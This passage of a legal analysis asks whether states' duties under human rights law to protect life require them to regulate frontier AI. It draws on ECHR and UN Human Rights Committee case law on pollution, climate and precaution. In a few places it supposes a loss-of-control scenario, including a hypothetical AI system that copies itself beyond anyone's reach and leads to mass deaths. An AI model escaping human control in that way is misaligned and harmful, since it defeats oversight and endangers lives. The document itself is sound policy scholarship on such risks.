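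The European Convention does not bind the United States, but American laws offer a useful comparison. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. WXXI News (2026) reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that developer registration begins in November 2026 and the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has followed with its own frontier AI law.

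At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Element | EU AI Act | California | New York | White House accord |
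|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Notification, no prior approval | None | Registration, no prior approval | None |
| Setting up | Risk assessment, mainly for models going on the EU market | Company writes and publishes its own safety framework | Much as in California | No binding rule |
| Operation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Company must follow its framework and report incidents within 15 days | Much as in California, with reports within 72 hours | Voluntary internal controls |
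| Security | Binding duty to protect the model and its infrastructure | Company must explain how it secures unreleased models | Much as in California | No binding rule |
| Supervision | Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines | Attorney general can seek penalties; no inspectorate | Special office in the financial regulator; civil penalties | External auditor and board committee; no legal sanction |

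None of these regimes requires a developer to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. This is a serious omission if the Court's statement that regulations "must govern" licensing is read literally. But none of the five judgments found a violation simply because a state had no licensing system, and the Court normally leaves the choice of means to states. A government could argue that notification, testing and a power to withdraw models achieve the same purpose. That defence would probably succeed if the authorities actually used that power.

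The AI Act has a more troubling gap at the setting-up stage. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. This matters little for a pathogen made with a public chatbot, but a great deal for loss of control, because that danger could arise inside the laboratory. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this does not give officials the power to stop that use.

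The general weakness of the American state laws is that they rely mainly on disclosure, with penalties for developers who fail to publish, report or keep to their own frameworks. In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights said that informing the residents would not have absolved Turkey without more practical measures to protect their lives. By that standard, a law under which a company chooses and publishes its own safeguards looks inadequate unless something else obliges the company to make them good enough. The White House accord falls further short, because the Court requires states to make protective measures compulsory.

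Within the EU, a claim would have to focus on supervision. After *Kolyadenko*, it would depend on how supervision works in practice, but there is little practice to judge because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. The claimant would also have to explain why a member state should be held responsible for any failure, since the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these models and the EU is not a party to the Convention.

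The claim is simpler against a Convention state outside the EU that hosts an AI developer and has no binding rules on frontier models. That state's position would resemble Malta's before 1987, except that the evidence on asbestos already included many deaths.

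## What counts as a reasonably foreseeable threat for the UN Human Rights Committee, and how near must it be?

The UN Human Rights Committee's phrase "reasonably foreseeable threats" sets no limit on how far away the danger may be, unlike the European test of a real and immediate risk. The Committee has not defined the phrase precisely, so readers have to infer its meaning from General comment No. 36, the records of its drafting, and decisions on complaints about pesticides in Paraguay and rising seas in Kiribati and northern Australia. The general comment is more favourable to a claim about AI than the decisions are.

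### Foreseeable threats from private actors

Under paragraph 7 of the general comment, a state may breach the right to life even if nobody dies. In support, the Human Rights Committee cites *Chongwe v. Zambia*, in which police had shot and wounded an opposition politician. Someone complaining about an AI system that nobody has built would be asking the Committee to go further and find a breach based on a predicted danger, not an attack that had already happened.

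The most useful sentence for such a complaint is in paragraph 18, where the Committee reads the words "protected by law" as requiring states to adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private actors. This resembles the European framework duty, though the Committee does not list what the laws must contain.

An earlier draft of the sentence covered all "possible" threats, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3321st meeting* (2016). Anja Seibert-Fohr, a Committee member, proposed "foreseeable" instead, to match the International Court of Justice's case law on the Genocide Convention. Yuval Shany, who drafted the general comment with Nigel Rodley, accepted the change. A claimant therefore cannot rely on the mere possibility of a disaster.

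Paragraph 21, the source of the due diligence standard, also requires "continuous supervision" of private entities, such as transport companies, hospitals and security firms. These examples are not exhaustive, though they do not include AI developers. During the drafting, Olivier de Frouville complained that requiring states to take only reasonable measures that did not impose disproportionate burdens was far less rigorous than the standard elsewhere in the text. Shany replied that due diligence was the right standard where the state was not itself responsible for the private party's conduct.

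Under paragraph 22, states must also protect people from foreign corporations operating in their territory. A country has this duty even if an American developer only sells access to its model there, though the country may have no power over how the company trains the model. The same paragraph covers harm to people abroad, which raises separate questions of jurisdiction.

The members came closest to discussing the European threshold when they debated this paragraph. Seibert-Fohr suggested limiting the duty over activities with effects abroad to those with "a real and immediate impact" on the right to life. De Frouville objected that this was too restrictive, because an activity's environmental effects might not become apparent for a long time. The final text refers to a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact".

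This exchange gives a claimant limited help, because it concerned one sentence about effects across borders and the Committee did not vote on whether to reject the *Osman* test in general. The endnote on due diligence in paragraph 7 also cites the paragraph of *Osman* that contains the real and immediate risk test, so a government could argue that the Committee meant much the same thing in different words. The claimant probably has the stronger argument, since the members knew the European wording and chose not to use it.

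### General conditions and early causes

Paragraph 26 concerns "general conditions in society" that may give rise to direct threats to life. The Committee's examples include gun violence, traffic and industrial accidents, pollution, disease and hunger. These dangers do not come from one identifiable attacker, and states can reduce them only with long-term policies. A claimant could argue that an industry racing to build AI systems it cannot reliably control is another such condition, though the Committee has not adopted that argument.

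Le Moli (2020) recounts, in a study of the Committee's work on the environment and the right to life, why Shany wanted this paragraph. He said it covered positive obligations of a "special character", which go "one step back" from a violation to its causes. In his view, states cannot protect life effectively if they ignore those causes and intervene only at the last minute.

The comparison suits loss of control very well, because rules made after people can no longer correct a system may be useless. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes it to support a general duty of precaution against grave but uncertain threats to human life. But although the comparison gives the best reason for acting early, Shany was using it to explain paragraph 26, which contains some of the general comment's weakest language. There the Committee writes that states "should" act, while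 in paragraphs 18 and 21 it speaks of obligations. Le Moli reports that in 2018 Shany told the members the word "should" sometimes appeared because they were walking "on the borderline of obligations and best practices".

A draft referred to conditions that "may eventually" give rise to threats, and the British government asked the Committee to delete those two words. Shany agreed that the expression was unnecessary in such a broad paragraph. The final text keeps "may" and drops "eventually". Shany's reason does not support reading the deletion as excluding remote dangers, though a government could try to read it that way.

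In paragraph 62, the Human Rights Committee calls environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development some of the most serious threats to the right to life of "present and future generations". It wants states to assess environmental impacts, give people access to information on environmental hazards and "pay due regard to the precautionary approach".

The members disagreed over how strongly to word the duty of precaution. The 2017 draft only required states to "take due note" of precaution, and some members wanted more emphasis on it, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Discusses Additional Paragraphs in Draft General Comment* (2017). The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) records that a year later de Frouville still found the wording "pay due regard" too weak and proposed "implement" or "comply with". Shany answered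 that precaution was controversial in international law and that a number of states had objected to including it. De Frouville said he had seen no strong objections and called precaution a cornerstone of international law.

Shany also offered to copy the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which states apply precaution according to their capabilities. He warned that this would introduce gradual obligations into the right to life, so that poorer states might owe less. The Committee kept "pay due regard", which obliges a state to consider precaution when it makes environmental policy but hardly requires it to regulate every kind of uncertain danger. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the passage concerns the environment, and their case for extending it to AI also depends on other areas of law.

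UN Geneva reports that in July 2017 the Committee's members provisionally adopted a draft paragraph defining a victim as someone who had suffered a direct violation or faced "an imminent prospect" of one. Some members feared that governments would treat this as a fixed standard, when the Committee had always decided the matter case by case. The final general comment omits the paragraph. This kept imminence out of the Committee's account of the duty itself, though complainants must still be victims.

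### What the United States and other governments disputed

The Committee adopted the general comment unanimously in 2018 after three years of drafting, during which several governments objected. Le Moli reports that the United States, Australia and Denmark were concerned that the Committee was creating new legal obligations. Shany replied that the Committee was setting out how it expected states to implement their existing obligations. Canada questioned the idea of a right to "life with dignity", and Shany refused to drop it.

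In its written observations of October 2017, the United States challenged the basis for any claim about AI companies. It objected to the Committee's view that the duty to protect extends to violations by private persons and entities, and it disputed that the Covenant applies beyond a state's own territory. If the United States is right on the first point, the Committee cannot find it in breach for leaving a private laboratory unregulated, however foreseeable the danger.

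The Committee's interpretation has more support. It matches the Committee's own general comment of 2004, and other human rights bodies take the same approach. But the Committee cannot bind the United States to its reading.

### Pesticides in Paraguay

In *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* (2019), the Committee applied the test to a danger that had already caused harm. EJIL: Talk!'s *Human Rights and the Environment* describes it as the first case in which the Committee dealt with the duty to protect people from environmental degradation under Articles 6 and 17 of the Covenant. Article 17 protects private life, family and home.

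The complainants belonged to farming families in Curuguaty, a district where large producers grew genetically modified soybeans and sprayed them heavily with pesticides. Le Moli recounts that the chemicals contaminated the water, killed breeding animals and fruit trees, and made two streams useless for fishing. In 2011 a 26-year-old farmer, Mr Portillo Cáceres, died, and others were poisoned.

In April 2011 a Paraguayan court concluded that the environment ministry and the plant health agency had enabled serious physical harm by failing in their duties. But the producers kept using large quantities of chemicals without environmental permits or protective measures. Eight years later the investigation had made no progress.

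The Committee held that Paraguay could reasonably have foreseen that the spraying threatened the complainants' lives. It based its finding of a violation of Article 6 on the poisonings, which the Paraguayan court had already recognised, and on the death. It found a breach of Article 17 because Paraguay had no adequate controls over illegal pollution, and a further breach because the victims had no effective remedy. It called on Paraguay to investigate, to punish those responsible and to pay compensation.

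Foreseeability was easy to establish in the Paraguay case. Officials had the evidence in a judgment from their own courts, and people living beside the fields were already ill. The decision would help after an AI accident, particularly if a regulator had known that a developer was breaking its rules and let the work continue. But it gives no guidance on how much warning a state needs when nobody has yet been harmed.

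### Kiribati and the years that remained

Ioane Teitiota complained about a danger that was still growing. He came from Tarawa, an atoll in Kiribati, and had sought asylum in New Zealand. He argued that the rising sea had reduced the habitable land, causing violent disputes over what was left, and that salt water was contaminating the fresh water. New Zealand refused him protection and sent him back. According to the ELENA Forum's *Human Rights Committee views on the alleged risk to right to life*, New Zealand's immigration tribunal had found that he did not objectively face a risk of persecution because of land disputes.

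*Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2019) was harder to win than an ordinary complaint about a failure to protect because it concerned whether New Zealand could deport Teitiota. In deportation cases, the Human Rights Committee requires the risk to be personal. Under paragraph 30 of the general comment, general conditions in the receiving country are enough only "in the most extreme cases". Le Moli adds that the Committee would overturn New Zealand's assessment only if it was clearly arbitrary or amounted to a manifest error or a denial of justice.

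The Committee accepted that sea level rise was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable, but it found no violation. Teitiota had put the time available at 10 to 15 years, and the Committee thought this could be enough for Kiribati, with international help, to take protective measures and, if necessary, relocate its people. New Zealand's authorities had examined the measures Kiribati was already taking, and the Committee saw no clear error in their assessment.

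The Committee did not treat likely harm as enough on its own. It also considered what could happen between the complaint and the harm, including action by a government other than the respondent state. But it added that life in a country at risk of disappearing under the sea may become incompatible with the right to life with dignity before the country is submerged, so a deporting state cannot wait until then to stop returning people there.

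Two members dissented, mainly because of how the family was living at the time. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought the majority had set the threshold too high, and that waiting until deaths were frequent made no sense as a way of protecting life. Vasilka Sancin argued that water described as potable is not necessarily safe, and that New Zealand should have shown that the family would have safe water to drink. Neither member offered a theory of dangers that lie entirely in the future.

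### Why the Torres Strait Islanders won without Article 6

The complainants in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) were Indigenous people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. They complained that their own government had failed to protect them, so the special rules on deportation did not apply. Flooding and erosion had already damaged their land, and they said their islands could become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. They wanted Australia to cut emissions and build better defences such as seawalls.

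Australia denied that Article 6 obliged it to prevent foreseeable deaths from climate change. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, Australia also argued that a broad reading of the right to life would blur the line between the Covenant and its sister treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. The Committee rejected Australia's narrow reading and accepted that the effects of climate change can be reasonably foreseeable threats under Article 6. This part of the decision is the most useful for AI because it applies the duty to protect life to a gradual danger with many causes.

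The islanders nevertheless lost under Article 6. The Committee found that they had not shown effects on their own health, or a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical endangerment or extreme precarity that could threaten their lives. Much of their evidence concerned their culture, which a different article covers. As in the Kiribati case, the Committee reasoned that 10 to 15 years left time for the government, here Australia's, to act. Australia was building seawalls and taking other measures, and the Committee could not conclude that these would be insufficient to protect life.

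In this decision, the Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, and Druzin and colleagues cite it to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee also used that time frame as a reason for finding no breach. The decision is therefore good authority that the Committee will examine a distant threat, but not that such a threat is enough to establish a breach.

The islanders won under Article 17 because the damage to their homes and family life had already begun. They had asked for seawalls for years, and Australia had not explained the delay in building them. They also won under Article 27, which protects minorities' right to enjoy their own culture, because Australia had failed to take adequate measures in time to preserve their traditional way of life and their ability to pass it on to their children. Although the Committee counted the seawalls in Australia's favour when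 it considered future deaths, the delay in building them counted against Australia when it considered harm that had already occurred.

A claimant worried about AI could not easily repeat this success. Someone whose hospital had lost power in an AI cyberattack might have existing harm to point to, but someone who fears losing control of AI does not. Article 27 also protects minorities, not the public at large.

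Muhumuza dissented again, arguing that Australia had breached the right to life by failing to prevent foreseeable loss of life. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Sancin also disagreed with the majority on Article 6, in a joint opinion. They objected that the majority had taken its standard of a "real and foreseeable risk" from the Kiribati case, which was about deportation. They preferred the standard in the general comment, under which a threat need only be reasonably foreseeable, and thought the islanders' evidence met that standard.

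The joint opinion makes a strong point. It makes sense to require a personal risk before preventing one person's removal, but a duty to legislate protects everyone, and the Committee did not include that requirement in paragraph 18. Still, the dissenters had evidence of actual floods and erosion, and they did not say that expert predictions alone would have been enough.

### Time to harm, time left to act, and certainty

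The Committee's decisions are consistent with three ideas of how near a threat must be. It has not distinguished between them, perhaps because it did not need to. In the climate cases, governments could keep building defences or moving people for much of the time before the islands became uninhabitable. For a loss of control over AI, the three ideas would give different answers.

**Time to harm** is the number of years before people die. A claim about loss of control is weak on this reading because nobody knows the date. The Committee has not set a cut-off, and the figure of 10 to 15 years should not be treated as one because it came from the complainants. The general comment does not support a fixed limit either. De Frouville objected to "real and immediate" because some effects take a long time to appear. But a claimant who cannot offer even a rough date would find it hard to show that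 her own life is under threat.

**Time left to act** is the period during which a government can still prevent the harm. This reading fits the Committee's reasoning best, because the years mattered in both climate cases as time in which governments could act. Suppose that in two years a developer will finish a system that can copy itself beyond anyone's reach, and that mass deaths will follow ten years later. The deaths are twelve years away, about as distant as the danger to the islands, but on this reading the threat is near because the last chance to act is two years away. After that, no government can do anything comparable to building a seawall or moving the population somewhere safe.

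No decision of the Committee goes that far. The argument reverses reasoning that the Committee used to reject claims, and a government could easily reply that the complaint is premature because intervening action is still possible. It could give the same reply every year until it was too late. The rule in paragraph 7 that a state can be in breach before anyone dies would then have very little effect.

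In both climate cases, the Committee considered whether the responsible government was using the time it had to act, and it gave weight to the measures under way. On the better reading of these decisions, having time to act should excuse a state only if it is acting. A government with no controls on frontier AI therefore could not rely on *Billy* in the way Australia could. The claimant would still have to say roughly when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass, and what the state should do before then. A claim that catastrophe could come some day from some laboratory would probably not be enough, but she might point to a planned training run, or to the release of a model that nobody could afterwards recall.

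**Certainty** is how likely the harm is to happen. A high probability does not guarantee that a complaint will succeed. In the Kiribati case, the Committee accepted that the islands would probably become uninhabitable but still found no violation. Some probability is clearly necessary, however. In the Paraguay case, there was a court judgment and farmers had been poisoned, and the Pacific complainants could rely on the established science of sea level rise. For loss of control over AI, there are arguments, experiments and expert warnings, but no agreement on its mechanism or probability.

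The claim is most open to challenge on whether the threat is reasonably foreseeable. Having little time left to act makes it urgent to decide whether the danger is real, but isn't evidence that it is. The Committee has never said how likely a threat must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, or whether a lower probability is enough when the possible death toll is enormous. The drafting record establishes only that the threat must be more than possible.

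## Does disagreement among experts excuse a state that does nothing?

A government with no controls on frontier AI would probably defend itself by pointing out that experts disagree about whether the technology could kill on a mass scale. The European Court of Human Rights has heard similar defences in pollution cases. It rejected two of them, relying partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.

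### Cyanide at Baia Mare

Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived near a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania, whose operator had a permit to use sodium cyanide. In 2000 a dam broke and released 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water, according to ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009). The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) adds that Hungary put the loss at 1,000 tonnes of fish. The Romanian government then issued new permits for the company to keep storing chemicals in the same reservoir. Vasile Tătar believed the pollution had given Paul asthma, but the authorities dismissed his complaints.

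The two sides relied on conflicting studies. In the French text of the judgment, published by Revue générale du droit, the applicants cite a 2004 World Health Organization study and hospital statistics showing a rise in such illnesses between 1999 and 2001. Romania cited a 2001 study, which it said had found no causal link between cyanide and respiratory disease, and noted that mines in about 90 countries used the substance. The Court nevertheless held unanimously that Romania had violated Article 8 because it had failed to assess the risks of the company's activity and take suitable measures. Druzin and colleagues note that the Court invoked the precautionary principle to support this conclusion.

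*Tătar* offers only modest support for a claim about the right to life. The applicants relied on Article 2, but the Court examined their complaint under Article 8 instead. The judgment describes precaution as having become a legal norm in Europe, but it is referring to the European Union's Maastricht Treaty, not the Convention. The dispute was about Paul's asthma, since everyone knew that cyanide was poisonous and that the dam could break.

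### Toxic waste in Campania

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied precaution to the right to life itself. The case concerned the "Terra dei Fuochi" (Land of Fires), an area of ninety municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there. Traffickers brought hazardous waste from northern Italy, relabelled it as harmless and put it in quarries, waterways and pits on farmland that was sometimes still used for crops. They also mixed some of it into compost.

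Italy's own institutions had documented much of this. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that the authorities had known about buried hazardous waste since at least 1988, and that cancer death rates had doubled in thirty-five municipalities. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups described the dumping to parliament, and the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. In 1998 a second commission called for research into a possible link between the waste and the cancers. Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environment agency found about 980 illegal dumps.

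In 2004 a study in a medical journal reported high cancer mortality in part of the area. One of its two authors thought the data suggested that the waste was a cause, and both wanted an urgent investigation. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its personnel living in the area, even though the Italian authorities had made little information available. Italy adopted its first general measure to find out the extent of the contamination in December 2013.

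Before the Court, Italy did not appear to dispute that the waste released carcinogens such as dioxins, or that exposure to them endangered life. It argued that nobody had scientifically proved a link between the pollution and the illness of any particular applicant.

The Court first had to decide whether Article 2 applied, which for dangerous activities requires a "real and imminent" risk to life. A risk is real if the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminent if the threat is close both physically and in time. The Court found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk, relying on what the authorities knew about the dumping and on early health studies. Those studies had not established a definite correlation with disease but had raised "credible prima facie concerns".

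The Court found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state had listed as affected, and because the pollution there had been continuous and unavoidable for decades. It did not ask when any of them might fall ill or die, so in effect only the exposure had to be imminent. This reasoning would help someone who already lives with a danger from AI, but not someone who fears a system that does not exist yet. The Court also declared inadmissible the complaints of applicants who had not shown a connection to the listed municipalities.

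In response to Italy's argument about scientific proof, the Court cited *Tătar* and said that the authorities had long known of the general risk, and that uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular applicant could not cancel their duty to protect life. One of the most important parts of that duty is to investigate the risk and assess how serious it is. If uncertainty cancelled the duty, a state could avoid it by failing to investigate and then pleading ignorance.

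The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 2. They allowed Italy wide latitude in choosing its measures but asked whether it had acted with the diligence the threat required. They called the delay until 2013 "unacceptable" and the earlier measures "fragmented at best". In 2021, officials still had not begun testing some of the land. The Court gave Italy until the end of April 2027 to introduce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

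*Cannavacciuolo* helps a claimant on AI in a way that has little to do with science. The Court acknowledged that most of its earlier cases had involved a single identifiable source of pollution, or an industry that the state already regulated. In Campania, private parties operated many sources outside the law. A state therefore cannot escape Article 2 merely because a danger comes from many companies and users whom it does not supervise.

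The judgment is less useful on uncertainty, because scientists knew that the waste in the ground and the air contained poisons. They were unsure which illnesses it had caused, and in whom.

### From a non-zero risk to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest argument for applying precaution to AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the probability is above zero.
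2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not justify delay.
3. Precaution is part of the positive obligation to protect life against large-scale, grave but uncertain threats.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk.

They leave it to others to work out what form the regulation should take.

The first premise, that the risk is not zero, is easy to accept but proves too little. Almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster, and the argument sets no threshold below which a state may ignore the danger. The premise would not satisfy the Human Rights Committee, whose test requires more than a possible threat.

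A rule that forbids every non-zero risk would forbid both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted. Druzin and colleagues themselves mention a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against disease outbreaks. If AI can save lives in this way, restricting it also carries a non-zero risk of deaths.

A claimant would do better to rely on one of at least three thresholds that courts have already used. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required caution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In a case about e-cigarettes, the Court of Justice of the European Union referred to "serious scientific information alleging the existence of potential risks to human health". The third is the phrase about credible concerns in *Cannavacciuolo*. All three require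 some evidence but not a numerical probability.

The second premise, which concerns the legal status of precaution, is disputed. The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and treaties on climate change, biodiversity and chemicals also include it. In its 2011 opinion, the tribunal noted a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 2024 it said that states must apply precaution to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

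However, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues record this in their notes, but in their conclusion they call precaution a general principle of international law without qualification. The later opinions have strengthened their case, but they show a trend towards a rule rather than an established one, and the 2024 statement concerned the sea.

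It also matters what the principle is supposed to do, because writers and courts use it in three ways:

- **Permission.** A state may regulate before it has proof of harm. Courts accept this version most readily, and it would help a government defend its AI law against a trade complaint. It doesn't help a claimant whose complaint is that there is no law.
- **Duty.** A state must act despite the uncertainty. A claimant needs this version, and support for it is more mixed. Even the strong language in the e-cigarette case came from a dispute in which a company was attacking rules that the EU had already made.
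- **Reversed burden of proof.** Whoever wants to carry out the activity must first show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, because developers are best placed to understand their own products, but they concede that the idea lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

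**From the environment to AI.** The precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration concerns measures to prevent "environmental degradation", and AI is not obviously an environmental problem. Druzin and colleagues reply that states developed the principle to protect human beings, and that it has since spread to public health, food safety and biotechnology. EU courts apply it to health and consumer safety generally. But the WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", and Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it was still restricted to the environment.

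The extension to public health is well enough established to make the pathogen case plausible, since an engineered disease threatens health whatever tools its makers used. Extending the duty to loss of control would be a larger step, and Druzin and colleagues cite no ruling that does so.

**Precaution and the right to life.** The third premise now has better support than the authorities cited in the article give it. *Tătar* was decided under Article 8. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for environmental harm, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights used similarly limited wording. In *Billy*, the Committee found no breach of Article 6, and the dangers in *Öneryıldız* and *Kolyadenko* were not scientifically uncertain. *Cannavacciuolo* is a stronger precedent because the European Court of Human Rights used precaution under Article 2 and found a violation. Even there, the Court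 used precaution to preserve a duty that arose from a known danger, and did not say that precaution could create a duty where the danger itself was in doubt.

**The duty to regulate.** The conclusion is also broader than the remedies in these cases. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy had to assess the contamination first and then manage the risks it found. It also had to inform the public and combat the dumping, which was already illegal. If a court followed the same order for AI, it would first ask whether the government had seriously examined the danger. A government that had done so and chosen light regulation might satisfy the court, but one that had neither examined the danger nor regulated it would be in a much worse position.

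### Do the benefits of AI justify waiting?

Critics of precaution argue that states have good reason to wait. John McGinnis, in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), saw an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at that time. He argued that AI's benefits were substantial and certain, while experts disagreed about whether there was an existential risk. He thought regulators should discount the danger because it was remote and unlikely, and wait until they knew more.

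Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin (2019), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a related economic argument. They warned that applying the precautionary principle to AI would harm growth and social progress by limiting innovation and discouraging adoption. They accepted some regulation but argued that exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary barriers when existing or more nuanced rules would deal with the real problems.

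McGinnis drew on Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), an influential attack on the precautionary principle. Sunstein argued that the principle could be paralysing because it might forbid both regulation and inaction. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should keep a large margin of safety and need less evidence that the harm is probable, but should still choose the cheapest means of achieving their aim. The Rio Declaration similarly calls for "cost-effective" measures, which requires comparing ways of reducing a risk, not calculating whether reducing it is worthwhile.

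This is a good answer to McGinnis's use of Sunstein, and it removes the need to quantify the risk before acting. But Sunstein was giving policy advice, which a court has no obligation to follow. His exception also assumes that people face a potentially catastrophic risk, which McGinnis doubted.

Human rights law already takes the drawbacks of state action into account through the limit on disproportionate burdens and the margin of appreciation. The benefits of AI can therefore reduce what a state must do, but they are a poor reason for doing nothing, because some measures barely affect those benefits.

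*Cannavacciuolo* also weakens the advice to wait until regulators know more. Waiting is defensible if the government uses the time to investigate. The Italian authorities waited almost two decades without systematically mapping the contamination, and the Court held the delay against them.

### Doubt about whether the hazard exists

Druzin and colleagues divide scientific opinion on risks into three categories: scientists agree that a risk exists, accept that it is possible without knowing how likely it is, or disagree about whether it exists at all. The article candidly puts extinction by AI in the last category, but this creates a difficulty for its argument. The waste in Campania and the cyanide in Romania were known hazards with uncertain effects, so a government can argue that neither judgment dealt with doubt about whether a threat exists.

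That reply is much weaker in two of the three test cases. Everyone accepts that pathogens can kill on a mass scale and that patients die when hospitals lose power. The uncertainty is about how much an AI model adds to an attacker's abilities, or how likely an agent is to carry out such an attack. A court could treat this as uncertainty about the size of a known danger, as it did in Campania, provided there was credible evidence of the AI system's contribution.

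In the loss-of-control case, experts dispute even whether the danger is real. There is no dioxin or cyanide to measure, and the systems that would pose the greatest danger do not exist. A government could argue that it has not long known of any "general risk", and that the reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo* therefore does not apply.

The claimant's best answer is that the Court's concern about ignorance applies here too. If doubt about a hazard's existence removed the duty to investigate, a state could preserve the doubt indefinitely by refusing to investigate. But the Court tied its reasoning to the "specific circumstances" of Campania, and without some threshold a state would have to investigate every imaginable disaster.

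The most defensible compromise is a duty that grows with the evidence. Credible concerns would require the state to investigate, and its findings would determine whether it had to license, restrict or stop the activity. No court has adopted this approach for a hazard whose existence is in dispute, but it follows the order of duties in *Cannavacciuolo* and avoids treating every non-zero risk as a reason to regulate. A state that had carefully investigated loss of control and found the concerns unfounded would have a good defence, while one that had never investigated would have to persuade the court that the warnings were not credible enough to require it.

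## Would a court find that states know of a catastrophic risk from AI?

By October 2026 both sides in a case about AI would have plenty of evidence to file. A court would judge a government by what it knew or ought to have known at the time, so an incident in July 2026 cannot show that a state was at fault in 2023. How specific that knowledge was would also matter. The officials in *Öneryıldız* had been warned about one particular rubbish tip, whereas a government may know only that some scientists worry about AI.

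### Official statements

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised in a declaration that the most advanced AI brings particular safety risks, including misuse and problems of control, and asked for a shared scientific assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment, produced with guidance from over 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. China, India, Germany and the United Kingdom are among them, but the United States is not.

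This is the best document for showing what many states know. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided the secretariat. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page on the findings, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), names the scientist who represented Australia. These governments could hardly claim that they never received the evidence. They could answer that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. That answer is fair if they are accused of actually knowing of the risk, but weaker if they are accused of being in a position where they ought to have known.

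Both sides could also quote Bengio and colleagues on the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

For the United States, a claimant would need other documents. One argument made in 2023 relies on that year's update to the White House's strategic plan for AI research. The plan said that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the argument, the threat was foreseeable because the government had accepted that AGI could kill many people and knew that OpenAI and others were trying to build it. One objection is that the plan might not state an official position, and the argument's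 reply is that a White House office wrote it. The argument leaves some doubt about whether "existential" meant deaths, but the British government's apparent use of the word is offered as support for that reading.

The sentence shows only that officials knew of the concern and thought it worth listing in a research plan, not that they had assessed how likely the danger was. Likelihood matters because the Human Rights Committee deliberately removed merely "possible" threats from its test. The paper also suggests that even the European test of a real and immediate risk was met once ChatGPT made AGI seem more plausible, though it acknowledges that some respected experts dismiss the whole idea. But the public's surprise at ChatGPT is poor evidence that a later system will escape control.

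The plan better supports the narrower claim that a government that has named an existential risk in its own research strategy cannot easily explain why it never investigated that risk. A later administration may reject the concern, but it will still have the earlier administration's records of it.

### What the evidence shows about pathogens

Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI classed its models as "High capability", and Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. Both companies described these steps as precautions taken without definitive evidence that the models could give novices such help.

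A claimant would present these classifications as warnings from the companies that know the models best. The classifications are public, so a government that regulates technology ought to have read them. But the companies have said only that they cannot rule out a danger, which falls short of finding one. A government could also argue that developers have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful.

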